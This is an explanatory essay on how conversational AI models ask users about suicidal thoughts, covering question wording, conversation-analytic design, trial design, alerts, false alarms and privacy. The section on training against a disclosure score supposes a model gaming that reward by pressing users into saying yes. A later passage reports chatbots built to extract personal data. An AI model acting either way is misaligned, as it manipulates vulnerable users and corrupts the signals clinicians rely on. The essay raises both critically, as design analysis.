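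The first question stands alone at the end of a short message, so he can hardly miss it. The promise to return to sleeping tablets also matters because they are what he came for. Repeating his phrase lets him explain what he meant, whereas a paraphrase would have imposed the assistant's interpretation. By the time the assistant asks about suicide, he has given it a reason to ask, and hopeful wording would no longer fit. The assistant also treats "wouldn't do it though" as part of an answer worth exploring.

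The drawback of the second version is that he answers three questions before getting any advice about sleep, and he might have given up after the first if that advice was all he wanted. He might also have replied "just long", in which case the assistant should help with his sleep and come back to his mood later. The example shows what the choices look like in practice, but it can't show that they work because his answers are invented.

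### CADENCE

Spencer Hazel and Adam Brandt, who worked on the telephone assistant Dora, have developed CADENCE (Conversation Analytic Design for Enhanced Natural Conversation Experience), a method for this kind of design. It came out of a research fellowship in 2022 and 2023, according to Newcastle University's *Designing Conversational AI for Automated Healthcare Consultations*.

The method responds to a habit that Brandt, Hazel and colleagues (2023) describe in *From Writing Dialogue to Designing Conversation*: designers script voice assistants from memory and imagination. People are poor at remembering how they talk, so the scripts contain lines people wouldn't say and leave out common features of real talk. Brandt and colleagues argue that designers should start from recordings of real conversation, preferably in the setting where the assistant will work.

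Brandt and colleagues had first agreed with Dora's developers on a cycle of analysing calls to find where the conversation went wrong, proposing changes, and analysing new calls to see whether the changes had helped. The developers wanted help with how Dora handled misunderstandings. But the researchers noticed that Dora opened its calls quite differently from human clinicians, so they added the most distinctive part of CADENCE, a comparison of Dora with clinicians doing the same task.

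A developer could use the same steps to improve questions about risk. With users' consent, the developer would collect every point where the assistant asked about mood or self-harm, read what the users wrote next, and compare these exchanges with recorded consultations. Clinicians are a good model for cataract follow-up but often not for asking about suicide, since three quarters of the outpatient psychiatrists' questions favoured the answer "no". A developer who copied the most common wording would give the assistant the same bias. The developer should instead copy the questions after which patients said more, even if few clinicians use them.

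There is little evidence yet that CADENCE improves conversations. In 2024, Brandt and colleagues wrote that nobody had examined empirically how design based on conversation analysis could improve people's interactions with conversational agents. They have since shown that patients respond differently to newer versions of Dora, but those versions differ from the older ones in many ways. Hazel and colleagues suggest separating the causes with A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions, or with factorial experiments, which vary several features in combination.

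Language models also make the method harder to apply. When Dora ran on a script, the researchers could remove a misleading pause by changing the punctuation. Developers now give a model instructions that make certain wording more likely but don't guarantee it. They need to read new transcripts every time the model changes, even if the instructions stay the same.

Another limit is that nearly all the clinical studies of suicide questions come from Britain. Brandt and Hazel (2024), in *Towards interculturally adaptive conversational AI*, point out that an assistant modelled on one community's conversations will work more smoothly for that community than for others. The opening of a telephone call differs between Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and how directly a stranger may ask about suicide probably varies at least as much. Brandt and Hazel hope assistants will one day adapt to each user's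 conventions.

### A precedent: training doctors

Conversation analysts have already helped turn their findings into a training programme and test it on a large scale. The Dialogue Around Respiratory Illness Treatment (DART) programme aimed to reduce unnecessary antibiotics for children with coughs, sore throats and ear infections. It drew partly on conversation analytic research into how doctors present treatment advice to parents. Kronman, Gerber and colleagues, including Heritage and Robinson, report the trial in *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness* (2020).

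Fifty-seven clinicians in 19 American practices took part. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to four starting dates, so each practice served as a comparison until it started (a stepped-wedge design). Over 11 months, the clinicians received online tutorials and webinars on communication and prescribing, followed by short reminder videos. They also received four reports on their own prescribing, which used the rate of the lowest-prescribing fifth of clinicians as the goal.

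The trial covered 72,723 visits. The chance that a child got an antibiotic fell by 16% in the second stage of the programme, and was still 7% below its starting level two to eight months afterwards. These are relative changes. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in about 40% of visits overall, so a 7% fall means roughly three fewer prescriptions per 100 visits. Prescribing for viral illnesses, which antibiotics don't treat, fell by 40%.

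The communication training may have contributed little to this. Prescribing fell by 7% among the 16 clinicians who skipped some of the online material, 14 of whom looked at none of it, and by 8% among the 41 who completed everything. Both groups received the reports, which may account for most of the reduction. The clinicians who completed the training got better at choosing the recommended antibiotic for ear infections, while the others got worse, but the prescribing tutorials could explain that. A European trial that Kronman and colleagues cite provides better support for the communication training. In that trial, which covered 246 practices, online communication training alone reduced antibiotic prescribing for adults by 9%.

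Such training is hard to spread. Fiks, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling an Evidence-Based Pediatric Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, later tested online lessons and feedback reports across five health systems and found no significant effect overall. Only 14% of the clinicians opened all of the material, and 41% opened none. The lessons covered prescribing, so the result is only weak evidence about communication training, but busy clinicians would probably skip that too.

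Developers have a great advantage here, because a change to an assistant's instructions reaches every conversation the same day. But they should be wary of DART's other problem. If a developer changes the wording, the tone and the underlying model in one update and disclosure rises, nobody will know which change to keep.

### Measuring disclosure

A test of an assistant's questions needs a measure that depends on what users say. The simplest is a disclosure rate, which is the share of users with a known risk who state it within a set number of messages. If 290 users are known to have suicidal thoughts and 58 of them say so within five messages, the rate is 20%.

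Small decisions about counting make a large difference to the results. Users who leave early should stay in the total, because otherwise an assistant that frightens off the most guarded people would look better. Narrative responses should count if they express a wish to die, and two people should judge them separately. The judges should go by the user's own words, not the assistant's summary, which may contain guesses like the ones Shi and colleagues found. They also need to see the question, since a bare "yes" to "You're not feeling suicidal?" could mean that the user is suicidal or that they aren't.

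A good assistant needs more than a high disclosure rate, and the first other measure to check is the false alarm rate, the share of users without the risk whom the test records as disclosing it. If 500 of 10,000 users have suicidal thoughts and 30% of them disclose, there are 150 real disclosures. If only 2% of the other 9,500 users say something that counts as a disclosure, there are 190 false alarms, more than the number of real disclosures. Some of these may be true, because suicidal thoughts come and go and a person may develop them after the researchers measured the risk.

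Testers should also record the burden on users, such as how many questions they answer, how long they spend and how many give up. The most important group to check is people with no risk, because they are the majority and gain nothing from the extra questions. *Optimal Question Selection* makes a related comparison of each method's accuracy against the number of words in the conversation.

The assistant's reaction to a disclosure needs its own score. Otherwise an assistant could draw out a disclosure, reply with a telephone number, change the subject, and still get full marks. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) offers a way to do this. Forty-three therapists and trainees rated replies from an open model, OLMo-2-32b, using criteria that clinicians had written and checked. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model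 became less likely to invite them to keep talking. It would be good to score whether the reply straight after a disclosure invites the user to go on, and whether it attends to what the user said, because Goel and colleagues found that inattention to the disclosure was the main source of risky replies.

### Finding out who is at risk

To calculate a disclosure rate, researchers must know who is at risk without relying on the conversation. In the American trial of "something else" and "anything else", researchers solved the same problem by having patients list their concerns beforehand. For suicidal thoughts, researchers could use a confidential questionnaire that the assistant never sees. McCabe and colleagues cite supporting research in which patients played down the frequency and severity of their suicidal thoughts more with a clinician than in self-reports.

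The count would miss people who also hide their thoughts from the questionnaire. The disclosure rate would therefore describe only people willing to write the thought down somewhere, and they are probably easier to reach.

Filling in a questionnaire may also change what people say next. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* studied a form that patients completed before seeing a GP. Patients found it easier to bring up difficult subjects, including low mood, because the form had asked about them. If a questionnaire has the same effect in a trial, disclosure will rise in both groups, and the wording of the assistant's question may matter less than it would in ordinary use. Mixing the item on suicide with questions about sleep, diet and exercise should reduce this effect a little.

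The questionnaire also obliges researchers to act when they learn that someone is suicidal, without waiting to see whether an assistant finds out. They would have to offer help to everyone who reports such thoughts, whatever that person tells the assistant, and say so in advance. Some people would then leave the item blank to avoid a call. The trial would lose them, but withholding help to keep them would leave people in danger.

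### A trial of one word

A simple trial could give everyone the same assistant with the same instructions. At a fixed point, such as after the user's second message, the software would randomly insert one of two questions that differ only in the word "any": "Are you having any thoughts of ending your life?" or "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" The assistant would then follow the same rules for responding in both groups, and the researchers would count disclosures in each user's next three messages.

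A question that invites a "no" more strongly, such as "You're not having thoughts of ending your life, are you?", would be more likely to show an effect. But NHS England advises clinicians against such questions, and it would be hard to justify asking them of people who may be suicidal. The version with "any" is easier to defend because clinicians use such wording every day.

The number of users needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose the rate is 20% with one wording and 30% with the other. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

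n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 users at risk in each group. If 5% of users report suicidal thoughts, the researchers would need about 11,600 people across both groups to fill in the questionnaire. That is very large for a clinical trial, but a popular assistant has that many users in a few minutes.

Smaller effects need far more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

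| Rates to tell apart | Users at risk needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 53% and 90% (the American trial) | about 20 |
| 10% and 38% (plain "yes" answers to outpatient psychiatrists) | about 33 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |

The first row shows how a difference found in roughly sixty patients could be convincing. Planning for an effect that large with an assistant would be unwise. Even with 290 users in each group, a trial that found no difference at all would still be consistent with a true difference of about seven percentage points in either direction.

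Users should be assigned to a group when the question is due, not at the start of the conversation. If they were assigned at the start and half left before the question, rates of 20% and 30% would shrink to 10% and 15% of everyone assigned, and each group would need about 680 people. Software can easily assign users individually, but DART had to assign whole practices because a doctor can't unlearn a technique between patients.

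Because users are assigned at random, researchers could also run a version without a questionnaire. The two groups would contain about the same number of people at risk, so researchers could compare how many users disclosed in each group without knowing who was at risk. If 5% of users were at risk, they would need about 7,700 people per group to detect a rise in disclosure from 1% to 1.5% of all users. That is only a third more than the 5,800 per group who would have to fill in the questionnaire, and it avoids prompting them. But researchers couldn't tell real disclosures from false ones, and false ones would push the numbers up. This version would work best as a check alongside the main trial.

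A factorial trial could extend the same approach to timing by varying both the word "any" and whether the question comes early or late. Both comparisons would use the same users. This works well as long as the effect of the wording doesn't depend much on the timing. Finding out whether it does would take many more users.

### If a model learns from the score

A developer with a good measure of disclosure will be tempted to train a model on it. This rewards the model for conversations that score well, so it produces more of them. No one seems to have published a case of training on a disclosure rate, but the likely problems are easy to foresee.

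If the score covers only users at risk, the model isn't penalized for pressing people to say yes. It could ask about suicide in every message, or write "You've thought about ending it, haven't you?", and every extra "yes" from a user at risk would raise its score. Suppose such a model gets disclosures from 60% of users at risk, twice as many as before training, but also from 35% of everyone else. Among the same 10,000 users, real disclosures would rise from 150 to 300, and false ones from 190 to 3,325. The share of recorded disclosures that are real would fall from 44% to 8%, and a clinician reading them would soon stop taking them seriously.

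Users may make the extra statements without lying. A tired person may agree that they sometimes wish they could disappear, because the assistant suggested it and disagreeing takes effort. Others may say yes to get past the question, as some people gave false personal details to chatbots that asked for them bluntly.

Including users without the risk in training and penalising false alarms would remove the most obvious of these rewards, but not all of them. Training usually takes far more conversations than a trial with people could supply, so the developer would probably use simulated users, and the model would learn whatever makes those users disclose. If they disclose whenever an assistant asks three times, it will learn to ask three times. A penalty for each extra question would discourage this, but someone has to decide how many unwanted questions one real disclosure is worth, and the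 model will learn any mistake in that decision.

It would be safer to train the assistant on how to ask and react, using clinicians' judgements of whole conversations, and to keep the disclosure rate only for testing. Because the model has never trained on that rate, the developer can still use it to check whether the better questions lead people to say more. The developer should run this test with real users and read a sample of the disclosures to see whether people volunteered them or merely stopped saying no.

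## When can asking for more do harm?

An assistant that gets users to disclose more can leave some of them worse off. A question may upset a user, or an alert may reach a relative the user had chosen not to tell. The strongest argument against maximising disclosure is that users live with the consequences of what the company decides to ask.

### Does asking plant the idea?

Many professionals fear that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. In *Practitioners’ perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one person avoided the question for fear of triggering something. Another rejected this belief on a questionnaire but admitted in an interview that it worried them. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a 2015 survey of ethics committee members, 65% of whom were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

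The evidence on asking people about suicide is reassuring. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about them. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 articles and also found no significant harm. Blades and colleagues, in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found a small fall in suicidal thoughts (0.13 standard deviations) and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (an odds ratio of 0.714).

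That fall is weak evidence that asking helps, because it comes from comparing the same people before and after they were asked. People often join a study when they feel bad, and many would have improved anyway. Trials that choose at random who is asked avoid this problem, and they haven't found significant harm either.

Repeated questions also seem safe. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study in which researchers asked people about suicide and self-harm five times a day for a week. The questions had no detectable effect on any group, including people who had recently attempted suicide. According to *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, such questions very rarely cause distress, and suicidal participants are much more likely to feel relieved. However, a minority of the Indian women interviewed for *Women’s awareness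 of perinatal mental health conditions* thought that questions about suicide could cause distress or were unacceptable.

One commentator argued that ethics committees should consider that a single participant might attempt suicide after being asked about it. Nobody can rule that out, but someone might also die because no one asked. The objection is stronger for an assistant because it may ask far more people than a study does. If the question harmed one person in 100,000, a study of a few hundred people would almost certainly not detect it, but an assistant that asked ten million people would harm about a hundred.

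None of these reviews covers questions asked by today's assistants. Blades and colleagues' search ended in 2017. The people in these studies had agreed to take part in research, and researchers often have a plan for helping anyone in danger. In the Australian study, for example, a clinical psychologist assesses participants who report a recent suicide attempt. An assistant, by contrast, may ask about suicide when someone came for help with a spreadsheet and is alone at two in the morning.

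*Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* reports that most laboratory studies used procedures of low to moderate intensity. A plain question from an assistant is also mild, so the safety finding probably applies to it. This is less certain when an assistant keeps pressing for more.

What the assistant says along with its question could also do harm. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 63% of the 1,831 people who had seen self-harm or suicide-related content said it worsened their mood. Some had harmed themselves as a result, often in a similar way to what they had seen. An assistant should therefore ask users what they have been thinking about instead of listing self-harm methods for them to confirm.

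### What happens after a user says yes

People may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear hospital, the police or losing their children, or because they worry about who will read their records. McCabe and colleagues point out that others have already decided to die and do all they can to conceal it. A better question might prompt someone who is undecided to disclose suicidal thoughts, but it probably won't prompt those who have already decided to die.

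Users may tell an assistant more because they expect nothing to happen as a result. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide. An alert to her parents might have saved her life, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

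OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) gives privacy as the reason. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions notifying the police only for an imminent and credible risk to other people. A user who is suicidal and furious with a partner could fall under either rule, and few users are likely to know which one applies.

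Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. It is therefore unclear whether referrals are rising or how many were justified.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert for adults at risk of suicide. The user sets it up in advance by nominating one adult, who has to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the user's words.

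OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the company won't send the conversation for review or alert the contact unless the user gets this warning. This is a good feature because it gives users a chance to talk to the contact first. The sample alert also tells the contact that the system may have misunderstood.

The alert can help only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing mentioned the feature, and the chatbot at first did not seem to have information about it. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others, which gives them a reason not to nominate anyone.

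Parents can get alerts about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs, but the alerts may be unreliable. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI says that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers didn't wait long enough. The testers reply that several accounts had been linked for longer than that.

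Teenagers who know about the alerts may keep quiet to avoid triggering one. If the testers are right, teenagers who want a parent to find out may also wait for an alert that never comes.

An assistant should be able to tell users what will happen if they answer yes to a question. It could do this in one sentence, such as "I can't call anyone for you, but I can help you work out who to talk to", provided that is true. Some people will say less once they know an alert is possible, which is a loss, but people need to know who might find out before they can decide whom to tell.

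### Most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant asks 100,000 users about suicide, and 0.5% of them (500 people) are having suicidal thoughts. The question detects 90% of these, or 450. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500, or 1,990 people. Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged users, about 18%, are having suicidal thoughts.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on two of them.

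| Users at risk | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged users who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 450 | about 498 | 47% |
| 5% | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |

Detecting more of the people at risk hardly changes the share of flagged users who are at risk. Even if the question found all 500, that share would be only 20%, because there would still be 1,990 false flags. Asking only people who have already given some sign of distress raises the share much more, as in the last row. But some people at risk give no sign, and an assistant that waits for one won't ask them.

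Whether 18% is good enough depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to a second, kindly worded question, most of the 1,990 people will lose only a few seconds. If it sends police to their homes, the harm could easily outweigh the good. Even a correct flag here means only that someone is having suicidal thoughts, and few people who have them die by suicide.

A second question can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it again detects 90% of the people at risk but wrongly flags 10% of the others. That leaves 405 correct flags and 199 false ones, so 67% of the users still flagged are at risk. The calculation optimistically assumes that a user who misread the first question is no more likely than anyone else to misread the second. The second question misses another 45 people at risk.

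An assistant that asks everyone would produce more flags than reviewers could manage. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users. At the rates in the first row, asking a billion people would produce about 24 million flags, nearly 20 million of them false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they get. Adding millions of false alarms would delay help for people in danger.

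### What else a conversation gives away

A conversation about suicide is also likely to reveal things unrelated to keeping the user safe. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a language model could work out about a person from one conversation. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey, had one model play each person, and had another respond as a chatbot. A model that hadn't seen the profiles then tried to infer 21 facts, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

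It correctly inferred 33% of each profile on average with one guess per fact, and 41% with up to three. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, even though the simulated users had instructions to treat personal information as private. People in serious distress revealed no more than people in mild distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more.

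The higher figure is somewhat inflated because one of the 21 facts was a distress level with only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one. The simulated users revealed about as many kinds of fact as clients in real counselling sessions (9.0 on average, against 9.1), but not the same kinds. How depressed the person was came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how easy it is to work out who they are. For someone worried about an employer or an ex-husband, being identified may be the bigger danger.

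Someone could also design a chatbot to collect such facts. Zhan and colleagues built chatbots that sought personal data, and more than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed personal information, compared with 24% of people who got a form offering a more personalised chat in return. The chatbot that asked directly and the one that gave help first collected the most. The sympathetic one collected less, but people trusted it about as much as an ordinary chatbot.

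The abstract calls the sympathetic approach the most effective. It didn't collect the most information, but it got people to talk without putting them on their guard, as a good clinician tries to do with a frightened patient. So reading the transcript may not be enough to tell whether an assistant is caring for someone or exploiting them. A better test is whether the user would still have answered if they had known what the answer was for. Most people would probably accept a question about suicide from an assistant that used the answer to help them, but not from one that sold it to an advertiser.

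Even a well-meaning assistant should collect only what it needs. It may need to know which country a suicidal user is in to suggest the right helpline, but it doesn't need the name of their employer. A developer who rewards a model for every disclosure doesn't train it to distinguish between the two.

### Answering before asking

There is a good case that someone who asks whether they can drink alcohol with their antidepressant is entitled to an answer without being questioned first. Most people who ask have an ordinary reason, such as a wedding on Saturday, and would find it strange if a pharmacist insisted on discussing their mood before answering. People who are questioned each time will learn to stop mentioning the antidepressant or to ask elsewhere. The assistant would then know less about all of them, including those in danger.

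The assistant can answer first and then add one short question that the user is free to ignore, such as "How have you been since you started taking it?" This is almost no trouble for the wedding guest, and it gives someone who is struggling an easy way to say so. Someone at risk can ignore the question too. People often overlook a question after a long answer, so the answer should be brief. If the user doesn't respond to the question, the assistant should drop the subject unless the user later says something that suggests danger.

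The order should change when the answer could help someone harm themselves. If a user says that everything seems pointless and then asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, the assistant should ask about suicide before it discusses amounts. But a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets might ask the same thing, and has no time for questions about mood. The assistant should tell that parent to call emergency services or a poison centre straight away.
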